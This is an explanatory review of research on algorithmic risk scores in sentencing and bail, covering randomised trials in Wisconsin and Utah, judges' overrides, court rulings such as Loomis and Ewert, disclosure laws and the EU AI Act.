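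In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted to divert many low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail and prison, while a high score for a sex offence permitted a longer sentence. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

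In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the scores by comparing people on either side of a cutoff. People whose scores just earned a recommendation for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

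To measure the effect of adopting the tool, Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose offences made them eligible for a score with people whose offences did not, tracking both groups over time. Judges gave eligible people with high scores longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, and the overall use of jail and prison for nonviolent offences stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although moving prison time towards riskier people should have reduced it. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, and it could have missed a small improvement.

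Stevenson and Doleac's main explanation is age. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation for nonviolent offences. The table compares the actual change for young defendants, relative to older ones, with the simulated change.

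| | After Virginia adopted the tool | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | up 12% | up 53% |

Strict adherence would still have reduced incarceration overall, according to the published version. That estimate assumes lawyers would have made the same plea bargains under stricter rules.

Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit of locking them up. Near the cutoff, however, people who were incarcerated reoffended less for up to seven years after sentencing. Weak prediction is a more plausible partial explanation. Even a model they built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still sort many people by risk.

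Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find them useful. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found in Virginia's sentencing data that use of the tool also varied widely from judge to judge, and judges surveyed were divided in their attitudes towards it.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities grew across the state, although Black defendants had higher scores on average. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the courts adopted scores. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities did grow in the courts where low-risk ratings seemed to influence judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing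 to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. If judges had always followed the scores, the second cause would have been removed, but the simulation gives weak evidence that disparities would still have risen.

Average sentences for sex offences fell, contrary to the state's intention, even though the tool could only authorise longer ones. People just above the cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than people just below, but the average fell because judges became more lenient towards people with low scores. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than needlessly locking someone up. A low score may therefore protect judges from political blame, which is close to Albright's account of Kentucky. The sample was small, though, and judges may instead have come to think that people convicted of sex offences were less dangerous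 than they had believed.

### How good overrides are

Virginia's judges often departed from the tool, but the state's data could not show how well each judge did so. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) measured this for bail judges and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better.

A 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool recommended detaining people with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

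Counting the arrests that follow lenient overrides would be a poor test. A judge who releases more people will see more arrests, even if that judge ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues therefore ask how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of people as the judge. An invented judge who releases 800 of 1,000 defendants shows how this works:

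1. **Record the judge's result.** Of the 800 people released, 144 miss court or have a new arrest, a misconduct rate of 18%.
2. **Find the algorithm's 800.** These are the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. The judge jailed some of them, so their outcomes are missing.
3. **Estimate the missing outcomes from other judges.** As in New York, chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose judges who release 85%, 90% and 95% of people with such low scores see misconduct rates of 14.2%, 14.8% and 15.4%. Continuing the line to 100% gives 16%.
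4. **Subtract.** The judge's rate is 2 points higher than the algorithm's, so the overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The real gap averaged 2.4 percentage points, an increase in misconduct of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones.

The results depend heavily on the third step. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed that everyone in jail would have behaved well if released, and then that everyone would have behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got similar results from several ways of drawing the line, and many judges released nearly everyone with low scores, so the line did not have to extend far. The figures of 90% and 10% are estimates for the whole group, corrected for chance. Most judges heard too few cases for the researchers to say reliably whether a particular judge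 did better or worse than the algorithm.

The setting may also have made overrides look worse than they would elsewhere. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing and asked the defendant no questions. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants might learn more. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, a different tool's recommendations tended to do worse than the judge's decisions.

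### What sets the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the recommendation about as often as the others, for people with similar records, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The better judges and the other judges differed in how they used facts outside the formula. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests that they gained something from the rest of the report. The other judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information mostly added noise to their decisions. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warning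 signs that pretrial staff had noted, such as a threat to a victim. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling.

The weaker judges were also more likely to overreact to events. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained many more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* shows that their release rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points two work periods later, while the better judges' rate had barely changed.

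In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts could teach judges to focus on the factors the better judges emphasized. That is worth trying, but the better judges were 10% of 62, or about six people, which is too few to be confident that their habits explain their results.

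Public pressure does not seem to produce better overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. The judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid blame, or they may have ignored it and become tougher on high-risk defendants before an election.

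### Error or different aim

A judge who gives a short sentence to a 20-year-old with a high score may understand the risk and think that youth matters more. Sentencing law allows that. Stevenson and Doleac expect that the same reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, where the law is supposed to exclude it. If they are right, earlier studies, including the New York simulation, overestimated how often judges misjudge risk.

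Angelova and colleagues partly address this by repeating their comparison within groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. The results were similar. A judge who was merely lenient towards the young would still rank young defendants by risk, and would do as well as the algorithm within that group. The results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so the judges were not simply concentrating on the worst outcomes. These checks make it less likely that a different aim is the main explanation in that city, though they cannot rule out an aim that the records don't capture.

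Even judges' reaction to another defendant's violent crime can be interpreted in different ways. Angelova and colleagues treat it as a failure to filter out noise. Albright points out that it could also be self-protection, if judges expect more scrutiny after a shocking case. They would then be pursuing an aim, though not one that bail law recognises.

Lin and colleagues want judges to record risk estimates, which would help to separate these explanations, especially if judges also gave a reason for any override. If a judge's estimates are accurate and the judge still departs from the recommendation, the judge probably has a different aim. If the estimates are badly off, the departure is more likely to be an error. Researchers can also test some of the reasons. "Flight risk" is a prediction, so they can check whether similar people released by other judges missed court unusually often. "Too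 young for jail" is a value judgement that cannot be refuted with arrest records, but a judge who means it should also be lenient with other young defendants in similar cases.

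## Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. The county randomly selected which defendants would have a risk score at their first hearing, and the lab tracked each case for two years.

At a first hearing in the county, a court official called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out. The commissioner and both lawyers got a printout with the PSA scores and the recommendation from the county's matrix only if the case number was even.

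The lab's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), mentions other changes the county was making around the same time, including shorter waits for a first hearing, text reminders of court dates and an end to universal drug testing of released defendants. These reforms applied to both groups in the trial. In a before-and-after study, researchers could have mistaken their effects for those of the PSA.

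### Different decisions, similar outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. When the commissioner saw the PSA, decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. People with high scores got cash bail more often, and people with low scores got it less often. The table shows decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest.

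| | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

In the first year's cases, bail decisions also varied less when the commissioner had the printout.

Defendants were arrested again in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The lab found no significant difference in missed hearings, days in jail, arrests for violent offences or measures of racial fairness.

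Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. The trial covered roughly 4,700 cases, so the margin of error on the difference in new arrests is about 2.5 percentage points. The results rule out a large reduction, but not a reduction of one percentage point.

### Why outcomes might not have changed

The lab offers two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly by risk in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Closer supervision of people with high scores could have narrowed that gap, so its small size is not conclusive evidence against the tool.

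The other is that bail itself made little difference to behaviour. The lab estimates that only about 5% of defendants would have stayed out of trouble under one bail decision but not under another. Of 1,000 defendants, that is 50 people. Suppose the PSA changed the decision for 130 of the 1,000, as many as the shift at score 5 would imply. If those 130 were no more responsive to bail than anyone else, the number whose behaviour could change would be

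130 × 0.05 = 6.5

or less than 1% of defendants, which is too few for the trial to detect. On this account, a much better risk score would not have helped either, unless it happened to pick out the people who respond to bail.

### A commissioner who saw half the scores

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who conducted the great majority of the hearings, told the researchers that the PSA was "the best tool I have" and that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on arrests, missed hearings or time in jail. The results did not bear out his expectations.

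Hanson also thought he had become better at guessing what the PSA would have shown in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the PSA influenced his decisions in both groups of cases, and the trial understated the tool's effect.

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) raise a broader objection to such trials. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets scores in only half of cases might ignore them altogether. In one of their models, a judge follows the tool only after seeing its scores in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that showed scores in half of cases would find no effect, even though the tool would change decisions if the court used it in every case.

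Another of their models gives the opposite result, because a judge who learns of the tool's mistakes loses trust in it, and full adoption would reveal more mistakes. Raji and Liu simulated these models with Dane County data. This shows that such effects could distort a trial, but not that they distorted this one. Hanson clearly did respond to the scores. Researchers could measure the problem by giving some judges scores in most cases and other judges scores in only a few, but that requires many judges.

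### Testing the score without a judge

The trial compared the commissioner's decisions with and without the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for adding a third condition to the comparison, in which the court automatically follows the PSA's recommendation, although no defendant in the trial was treated that way. They applied the method to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's early data.

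Here a false positive means requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond, and a false negative means giving a signature bond to someone who is then rearrested. The team also repeats the analysis for violent arrests and missed hearings. Selective labels make it impossible to count false positives directly.

Randomisation nevertheless makes it possible to calculate exactly how much the PSA changed the commissioner's errors, apart from ordinary sampling error. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people:

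| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 550 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Let H be the number of people in each group who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. H is unknown, but because chance formed the groups, it should be the same in both. The false positives are the harmless people who did not get a signature bond:

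without the PSA: H − 560

with the PSA: H − 550

The PSA therefore added 10 false positives, whatever H is, and removed 10 false negatives, so the total number of errors did not change. The real result was similar. The commissioner agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% after seeing it, but the errors did not change significantly in number or kind.

For the PSA on its own, the method gives only a range. These are the real counts for the 943 people whose PSA results the commissioner did not see:

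| | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner gave signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the two agreed, they made the same errors, so only the 195 and the 89 matter. The court knows what the 195 did on a signature bond. Suppose 10 of them had a new violent arrest, which is close to the overall rate of 5%. Following the PSA would have avoided 10 false negatives but added 185 false positives. The behaviour of the 89 on a signature bond is unknown, so the calculation has to allow for both extremes:

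if none would have had a violent arrest: 185 − 10 − 89 = 86 more errors

if all would have had one: 185 − 10 + 89 = 264 more errors

The PSA does worse than the commissioner in both cases. The full method narrows the range by using recorded facts about each person and outcomes from the other half of the trial.

On the real data, following the PSA automatically would have produced significantly more false positives for all three outcomes. The evidence that it would have produced more errors in total is clearest for violence. Ben-Michael and colleagues claim the same for missed hearings in their introduction, but in their own analysis, which weighs the two kinds of error, the commissioner's decisions are better for that outcome only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing.

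For violence, the analysis favours the commissioner over the PSA alone if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent arrest. The lowest estimate that Chouldechova cites is that a missed arrest is 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who accepts that estimate would still prefer the commissioner, because 1 ÷ 2.6 is 0.38, which is above 0.35. For someone who thinks a missed arrest is 15 times as bad, the data do not show which is better. The analysis did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

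The method assumes that the printout could affect a defendant's behaviour only by changing the bail decision. Greiner and colleagues describe two other ways it could. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA aloud at the hearing. Staff who supervised released defendants generally followed the PSA's recommended level of supervision when there was a printout, and used their own judgement when there was none. If supervision changed behaviour, H would differ between the groups and would no longer cancel out. The trial's main comparison of outcomes avoids this problem because it measures the combined effect of everything the printout changed.

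### A language model as the judge

The same method can test any system that makes a recommendation from the recorded facts. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the facts that the PSA uses, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and give a reason. Like the PSA's, its recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions. It produced more false positives and more errors in total.

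The test used one prompt and one model, Llama 3, which newer models have far surpassed. Llama 3 also did not have the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments. The result is weak evidence about what current models could do, but researchers could test a newer model on the same cases without running another randomised trial.

The team also found that showing the PSA to the commissioner would help only when the scores for missing court and for a new arrest were both fairly high and the violence flag was present. Showing it in just those cases would prevent about one error per 100 defendants.

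### Utah: a tool more lenient than the judges

The lab ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision by reading a file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The file contained the charges, a short sworn statement (usually from the arresting officer), and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, it also contained the PSA. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

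The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Among Utah defendants whose judges did not see the PSA, the tool recommended release without bail for 66%, while judges granted it to 18%. When judges saw the PSA, they granted it to 24%. The PSA scores people the same way everywhere, so the difference between the two places must come from the local matrices, the judges and the mix of defendants.

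The published figures imply that about 16% of defendants had a new arrest within two years when judges did not see the PSA, and about 17% when they did. That difference could easily be chance. The PSA did distinguish between people to some extent. Among defendants given cash bail by judges who had not seen it, 14% of those it would have released had a new arrest, compared with 23% of the others.

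The lab also arranged trials elsewhere, including in Polk and Linn counties in Iowa. In January 2024 Griffin and colleagues promised Dane County a report on the combined results, but the report does not seem to have been published. Without it, it is unclear whether the lack of effect in Dane County is typical.

### Risk if released, or the effect of bail

Imai and colleagues argue that tools like the PSA predict the wrong quantity. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to be arrested if released, but a court choosing whether to require bail needs to know how much bail would change that likelihood. They propose "triage scores", which would account for what would happen under each possible decision.

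They divide defendants into four types. This invented example has two groups of 100 people:

| Type | New arrest if released without bail? | New arrest with cash bail? | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 55 | 75 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 5 | 20 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 35 | 3 |

"Backlash" might describe someone who loses a job while trying to raise bail money and then turns to theft. Without bail, 40 people in Group A (5 + 35) and 23 in Group B (20 + 3) would have new arrests, so a risk score would select Group A for bail. With bail, Group A would still have 40 (5 + 35), while Group B would have only 5 (2 + 3). Bail would therefore prevent 18 arrests in Group B without improving public safety in Group A, the riskier group.

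Whether to require bail from Group B also depends on how much harm bail does, because 75 of the group's 100 members would pay or sit in jail for no benefit. If requiring bail from one person does a tenth as much harm as a new arrest, requiring it from all 100 does as much harm as 10 arrests and prevents 18, so it is worth imposing. If it does a fifth as much harm, the total equals 20 arrests and bail is not worth imposing. Imai and colleagues also let a court count regret, an extra penalty for requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, or for releasing someone whom bail would have kept out of trouble.

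No one can observe which type a given defendant is, because each person gets only one decision. Researchers can estimate the totals under each decision (23 and 5 in Group B) if they assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, those who got bail and those who did not would have behaved alike under the same decision. This is a strong assumption, but it is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because judges saw only the files and the researchers obtained the same material. Even then, researchers cannot work out the mix of types from the totals. Group A's 40 and 40 could mean that bail helped five people and harmed five, or that it changed nobody's behaviour.

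When the team applied this framework to the Utah data, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the values the team chose. The more harm it attributed to cash bail, the more often judges did better with the PSA, because the PSA made them more lenient. The team has not built a triage score that a court could use.

The argument is strongest for cash bail and supervision. It is weaker for outright detention, because a person in jail cannot miss court or, under the trial's definitions, have a new arrest. The risk if released is therefore close to the risk that detention prevents, at least until the person gets out. For bail, the difference between the two can be large. If only 5% of defendants respond to bail, as the Dane County estimate suggests, it would not prevent a missed court date or new arrest for most people with high scores.

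### Why most overrides can be mistakes and the tool still do worse

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, whereas in Dane County the PSA on its own did worse than the commissioner. Both findings can be true, mainly because the two studies compare people and tools at different levels of harshness.

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, which tests only how well each ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations without adjusting them. When the commissioner did not see the PSA, he required cash bail for 25% of defendants, while the PSA recommended it for 36%.

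In a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, 250 would be arrested again if released without bail. The court's tool ranks defendants slightly better than the judge does, but the matrix recommends bail for many more of them than the judge would.

| | Bail required | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
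| Tool, at the matrix's cut-off | 370 | 234 | 114 | 348 |

The tool does better than the judge when both require bail from 250 people, but worse when the court follows the matrix. This court should therefore change its matrix before it abandons the tool. The matrix might also have been the problem in Dane County, but the lab found that the PSA sorted people poorly there, which is a reason to doubt that explanation.

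The Dane County commissioner heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who could supply facts that the PSA lacked, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from paperwork. The Wisconsin result also largely reflects the decisions of one commissioner, Hanson, who may resemble the minority of mid-Atlantic judges who did better than their algorithm.

Every judge in the override study had the algorithm's recommendation, so the study cannot show whether the recommendations helped. For example, a judge might make 340 errors alone and 320 with a tool that would make 300 by itself. The tool would have reduced the judge's errors by 20, even though overriding it led to 20 more errors than always following it. In Dane County, researchers could measure whether the recommendations helped, and they did not find a benefit.

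## Challenging a decision: court rulings, rights to reasons and whether the reasons are true

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah measured the average effect of a risk score across thousands of cases. A person sentenced partly on the basis of a score wants to know whether their own score was right and whether anyone has to check it. Courts have given different answers, largely because they disagree about who should bear the consequences when nobody knows how well a tool works.

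### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS scores in his pre-sentence report put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and gave him six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

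Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He could not test the score's accuracy because the vendor kept the formula secret. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The court unanimously rejected all three arguments, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

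On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could check what went into the score. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and his answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected any mistakes or argued that other facts made the score misleading. Loomis had also seen the same report as the judge, whereas in earlier cases a judge had relied on information the defendant never saw.

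Correct answers do not guarantee a correct score. In the Netherlands, someone could have confirmed every answer on their OxRec form and still received the wrong percentage, because the program applied the wrong formula. Loomis also could not tell how much 12 arrests counted, or whether 11 would have made a difference. Freeman argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court failed to protect due process rights.

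The court could check little about COMPAS, including how it used sex. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that the tool only compared men with other men. The formula was secret, so the two sides could not settle the point. The court still held that using sex made the scores more accurate, without establishing how COMPAS used it.

The ruling does limit what judges can do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who concludes that someone can't live safely under supervision will usually send that person to prison.

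Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now list those limits and give the judge five warnings:

- The vendor has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
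- COMPAS was meant for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the list as new research appeared. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't indicate whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low, or by how much.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it, even though, as Abrahamson wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

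Loomis would have struggled to win even if he had seen the formula, because the sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. An appeal court does not need to decide whether a score was right when the judge can point to other sufficient reasons for the sentence. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the vendor equivant, presents the ruling as affirming the use of COMPAS in sentencing. It did, but the court also said it was in no position to judge the research on whether COMPAS is accurate.

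### Who has to show that a tool works

The Indiana Supreme Court had been more confident six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik had scored 41 on the LSI-R, in the high-risk category, and the judge mentioned the score twice at sentencing. Malenchik argued that the tool was unreliable and discriminatory. The court replied that research had shown such tools to be valid and reliable, and that judges should consider the scores where possible. It did not require evidence that the LSI-R worked on people in Indiana.

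Malenchik also complained that defence lawyers did not get the scoring sheets before the hearing. The sheets matter because many LSI-R items depend on an official's opinion, such as how much room for improvement someone has. The court thought it enough that the defence saw the result and could argue against it. It also limited the use of scores, as the Wisconsin court later did. A score is not an aggravating factor and should not determine the length of a sentence, though it may affect how the person serves it.

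In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put more of the burden on the government. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Results from some of the tools had influenced Ewert's security level, the service's advice on parole, and its refusal to allow him escorted absences.

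Ewert could not prove that the tools were wrong about him. His own expert testified that the tools were probably biased, but that the bias could be slight or severe. The Federal Court of Appeal had rejected his claim because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous prisoners.

The Supreme Court disagreed. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 and could have researched them, but it had not. By seven votes to two, the court held that this inaction broke the law, whatever the research might have found. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required the service only to keep accurate records, such as the correct test score, and not to check whether the test worked. On their reading,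 Ewert would have had much the same protection as Loomis.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools exaggerated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Such evidence would most likely have come from the missing research. The court declared that the service had broken the statute but did not stop it from using the tools.

Progress since then has been slow. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) found that a scale used to set a prisoner's first security level still has predictive value for Indigenous men. That scale was not one of the five tools Ewert challenged, and a scale can rank Indigenous men well by risk while overstating the risk of all of them. The Office of the Correctional Investigator, the prison ombudsman, returned to the subject in its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024),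 six years after the judgment. According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), the ombudsman's recommendations included better communication of progress on assessment research.

### Scores that nobody could recompute

A case about Houston schoolteachers went further on secrecy than any of these. The school district rated teachers with a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated the software as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recompute the scores, and the district did not check them itself.

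In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because a typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The court suggested that if using a secret formula for employment decisions violated due process, the remedy was to stop the district from doing so. It did not order SAS, the company that owned the formula, to reveal anything. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

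This was a preliminary ruling by a trial-level court, so it does not bind other courts, and the teachers lost their other constitutional claims. An important difference from Loomis's case is that a low score could be the main reason for dismissing a teacher, while Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence.

### Trade secrets in criminal cases

The Houston solution is harder to apply when the state wants to keep using a tool and the defendant wants to examine it. In 2015 a California appeal court let the maker of a DNA analysis program withhold its source code from Martell Chubbs, who was charged with murder. The company argued that disclosure would help competitors and that scientists could test the program's reliability without reading the code.

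In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. The law protects such secrets mainly against business rivals, not defendants. Judges can order the defence not to share the material or use it outside the case, as they do in commercial lawsuits. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that courts too often deny defendants access to code, but thinks legislators are reluctant to act and so looks to measures within industry, including legal protection for whistleblowers.

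Vendors have some reasonable replies. A tool that scores thousands of people could lead to thousands of requests, and each disclosure makes a leak more likely. Northpointe has pointed out that the agencies using COMPAS can see its scoring logic. The DNA company was right that outsiders can learn a lot from testing, as ProPublica did when it measured COMPAS's error rates without the formula.

None of these replies helps a defendant who suspects a mistake in their own score. Error rates for a whole county cannot show whether one score is wrong, and an agency's access helps little if the agency never checks. Courts could often avoid the argument over source code by giving the defence the defendant's inputs and a way to run the program with those inputs changed. A competitor could reconstruct a simple formula from enough test runs, so a judge might still need to restrict who can run them.

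A 2019 Idaho law opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and bars the tools' makers and users from citing trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for information.

### California's reporting law

California passed SB 36 in the same year. The law requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools at least every three years and publish the items and their weights, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a client's score. The state must also report outcomes by risk level and how often judges depart from the tool's recommendation.

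The California Courts' *SB 36* (2024), a report required by this law, draws on more than 1.4 million jail bookings. But the reporting duty applies only where there is enough funding and the court can supply case-level data, and only the 17 courts in an earlier pilot programme had the systems to supply it. Four of them (Kings, Modoc, Sierra and Tulare) later stopped because of system problems, and Los Angeles stopped temporarily in January 2023. The law also requires figures by ZIP code, which could help reveal neighbourhood disparities, but about 66% of cases had no ZIP code.

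Such a law helps researchers more than defendants. The figures could show that a tool works badly for some group, but that would not in itself entitle anyone in the group to a new decision.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. A police force could not flag someone as a likely burglar solely because of their age, address and debts. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

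Other AI systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending count as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the systems work, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

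The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as criminal risk assessment. The right to explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it may have little effect before that date.

Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, which is probably why the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gives 2030 as the year the Act will apply to OxRec. A significant change to a system's design can make the duties apply earlier, so the Dutch probation service might have to comply sooner if it retrains OxRec, as the inspectors recommend.

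### Whether a simple formula is AI

These duties apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. The inspectors concluded that OxRec qualifies, because a computer derived the tool's weights from the records of Swedish prisoners. They decided that the probation service's three tools for sexual offences do not qualify, because people devised the scoring rules.

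In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find this distinction less secure than the inspectors suggest. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Researchers choose which facts to include and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network also learns combinations from the data, for instance that young people with many convictions form a separate group. A court could reasonably decide that only a system like the neural network infers anything.

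That line is hard to defend, however, because computer scientists routinely call equally simple methods machine learning. Naive Bayes, for example, is commonly used to filter spam, and it also just estimates weights within a fixed structure. The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, but they are not binding. If OxRec counts, the three other tools might too, since their points also came from statistical research.

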